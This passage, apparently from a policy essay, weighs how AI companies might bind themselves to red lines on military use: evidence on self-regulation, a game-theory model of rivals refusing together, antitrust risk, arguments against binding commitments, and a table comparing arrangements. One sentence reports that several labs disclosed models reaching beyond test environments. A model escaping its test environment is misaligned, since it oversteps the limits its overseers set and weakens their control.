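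Older industries offer better evidence about promises without penalties. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice that its members had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies, and found that members improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing the work.

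Self-regulation can work better under supervision. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to look for and report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them closely, and if they had made it without being explicitly threatened with punishment. Those with a history of breaking the rules were much less likely to keep it.

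Judging by these results, the accord's prospects are poor. No federal inspector checks the signatories' work, although SB 53 and the embedded evaluators provide some supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments, which companies are meant to prevent under the accord. The comparison isn't exact, since a regulator can measure a factory's pollution much more easily than a model's alignment.

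### When rivals refuse together

A buyer would have less power to punish an AI company for refusing its terms if the company's competitors refused too. In an invented example, a government wants AI without limits and can buy from two companies. The work is worth 10 units to the companies in total, and each loses 3 by signing terms it considers wrong. If only one refuses, the government gives the other all the work and punishes the one that refused, which loses 10. If both refuse, the government accepts their limits and divides the work between them, because AI with limits is worth 8 to it and no AI is worth nothing.

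| A | B | A's result | B's result | What the government would lose by dropping every company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Refuses | Signs | −10 | 7 | 0 |
| Signs | Refuses | 7 | −10 | 0 |
| Signs | Signs | 2 | 2 | No company to drop |

Each company does better by signing, whatever the other does. If company B refuses, company A gets 7 by signing and 5 by refusing. If B signs, A gets 2 by signing and loses 10 by refusing. So both sign, although both would prefer that neither did. The government loses nothing by punishing one company for refusing alone, but if it dropped both, it would have no AI at all.

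Suppose the companies promise each other that they will refuse, and a company that breaks its promise loses some of its reputation. If that loss is above 2, a company that expects its rival to refuse will refuse too. But a company that expects its rival to sign will still sign unless the loss is above 12. Between 2 and 12, each company does whatever it expects the other to do, so a little doubt can undo the agreement. Doubt is more reasonable when there are more suppliers. If three rivals each have an 80% chance of keeping their word, and decide independently, there is only a 51% chance that all three will.

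OpenAI had made no binding promise to refuse, so it could sign with the Pentagon in February despite Altman's support for the red lines and the employees' letter. OpenAI would argue that it kept the principle and accepted different wording. The Pentagon still had another supplier, and in April Google agreed to even looser terms.

The solidarity made Anthropic's punishment less severe. Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept selling Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and employees of rival companies supported Anthropic in court. In the example, this would reduce the loss of 10. The government's loss from punishing a single company would stay the same, because it depends on whether anyone else will do the work. In Anthropic's case, that loss was somewhat above zero, since the Pentagon needed months to move its classified work to other suppliers.

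A formal pact to refuse the Pentagon's terms might also break antitrust law, which treats some agreements among competitors not to supply a customer as illegal boycotts. In 1990, the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city paid them more, even though they said they were also making a political point. In 1978, the Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected public safety. AI companies would have a better case than the lawyers, because they would be turning down money rather than demanding more. But the Justice Department, which answers to the same President as the Pentagon, would be one of the agencies deciding whether to sue.

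Companies run less antitrust risk if each adopts its own policy without consulting the others, or if they lobby together for a law. The Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government approves, but this doesn't help companies that want to refuse the government.

### The case against binding

A binding commitment can lock a company into a mistake. Anthropic rightly dropped its hidden restriction on Fable 5 within two days of the model's release. If the restriction had been in its charter, changing it might have taken months. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is also meant to depend on how reliable AI systems are, so a permanent ban would go further than his argument. Swings in opinion and policy make binding commitments riskier, and a company that commits too rigidly could lose the money it needs for safety work, or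 go out of business.

These arrangements may leave the wrong people in control. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing Anthropic's trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders' control is a similar gamble, and public shareholders can't reverse it even if it turns out badly.

Private limits on an elected government also raise a question of legitimacy. When one company refuses, officials can buy elsewhere or ask Congress for a law. If every capable supplier refused together, a few executives would in effect set the country's policy on military AI. The trustees would not make this more democratic, because they choose their own successors. A joint refusal would therefore protect a red line best but be the hardest arrangement to justify. Anthropic's defenders can fairly answer that free countries normally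 let suppliers decline work and that Congress could settle the matter, but this answer defends one company's refusal much better than an agreement among all of them.

A company could avoid much of this difficulty by committing to a procedure, such as publishing any change to its red lines six months before acting on it. The company could still correct a mistake, and elected officials would still have the last word, but staff and customers would have time to object or leave. No AI company appears to have made such a commitment about military use.

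### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What it binds | Who can undo it | What undoing it costs | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer's use of the model | Supplier and customer together | Little, unless the text is public | Often not |
| Technical restrictions | What the model will do | The supplier, in a new version | Engineering work; perhaps government approval | Only if users test for it |
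| Public benefit status | How directors weigh decisions | Shareholders, by changing the charter | A formal vote and bad publicity | Yes, but not if directors merely ignore it |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who sits on the board | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | A public quarrel with the trustees | Probably |
| Founders' Class F share | Public shareholders | The founders, by leaving | Their control of the company | Yes |
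| OpenAI's agreement with California | Control of the company and its safety committee's powers | OpenAI and the attorney general together | A negotiation with the state | Probably, but not if the committee simply never acts |
| SB 53 | Compliance with the company's own framework | The company can rewrite the framework; California or Congress can change the law | A published reason; up to $1 million for each violation | Yes, if the text changes; less surely if conduct does |
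| Embedded evaluators | What the company can hide | The company | Embarrassment | Yes, if access ends; less surely if it shrinks |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside checks | Any signatory | Reputation, and perhaps the President's anger | Only if an evaluator or employee speaks |
| Joint refusal by rivals | Each rival's freedom to take the work | Any one rival | Reputation among its peers and staff | Yes, once someone announces a deal |
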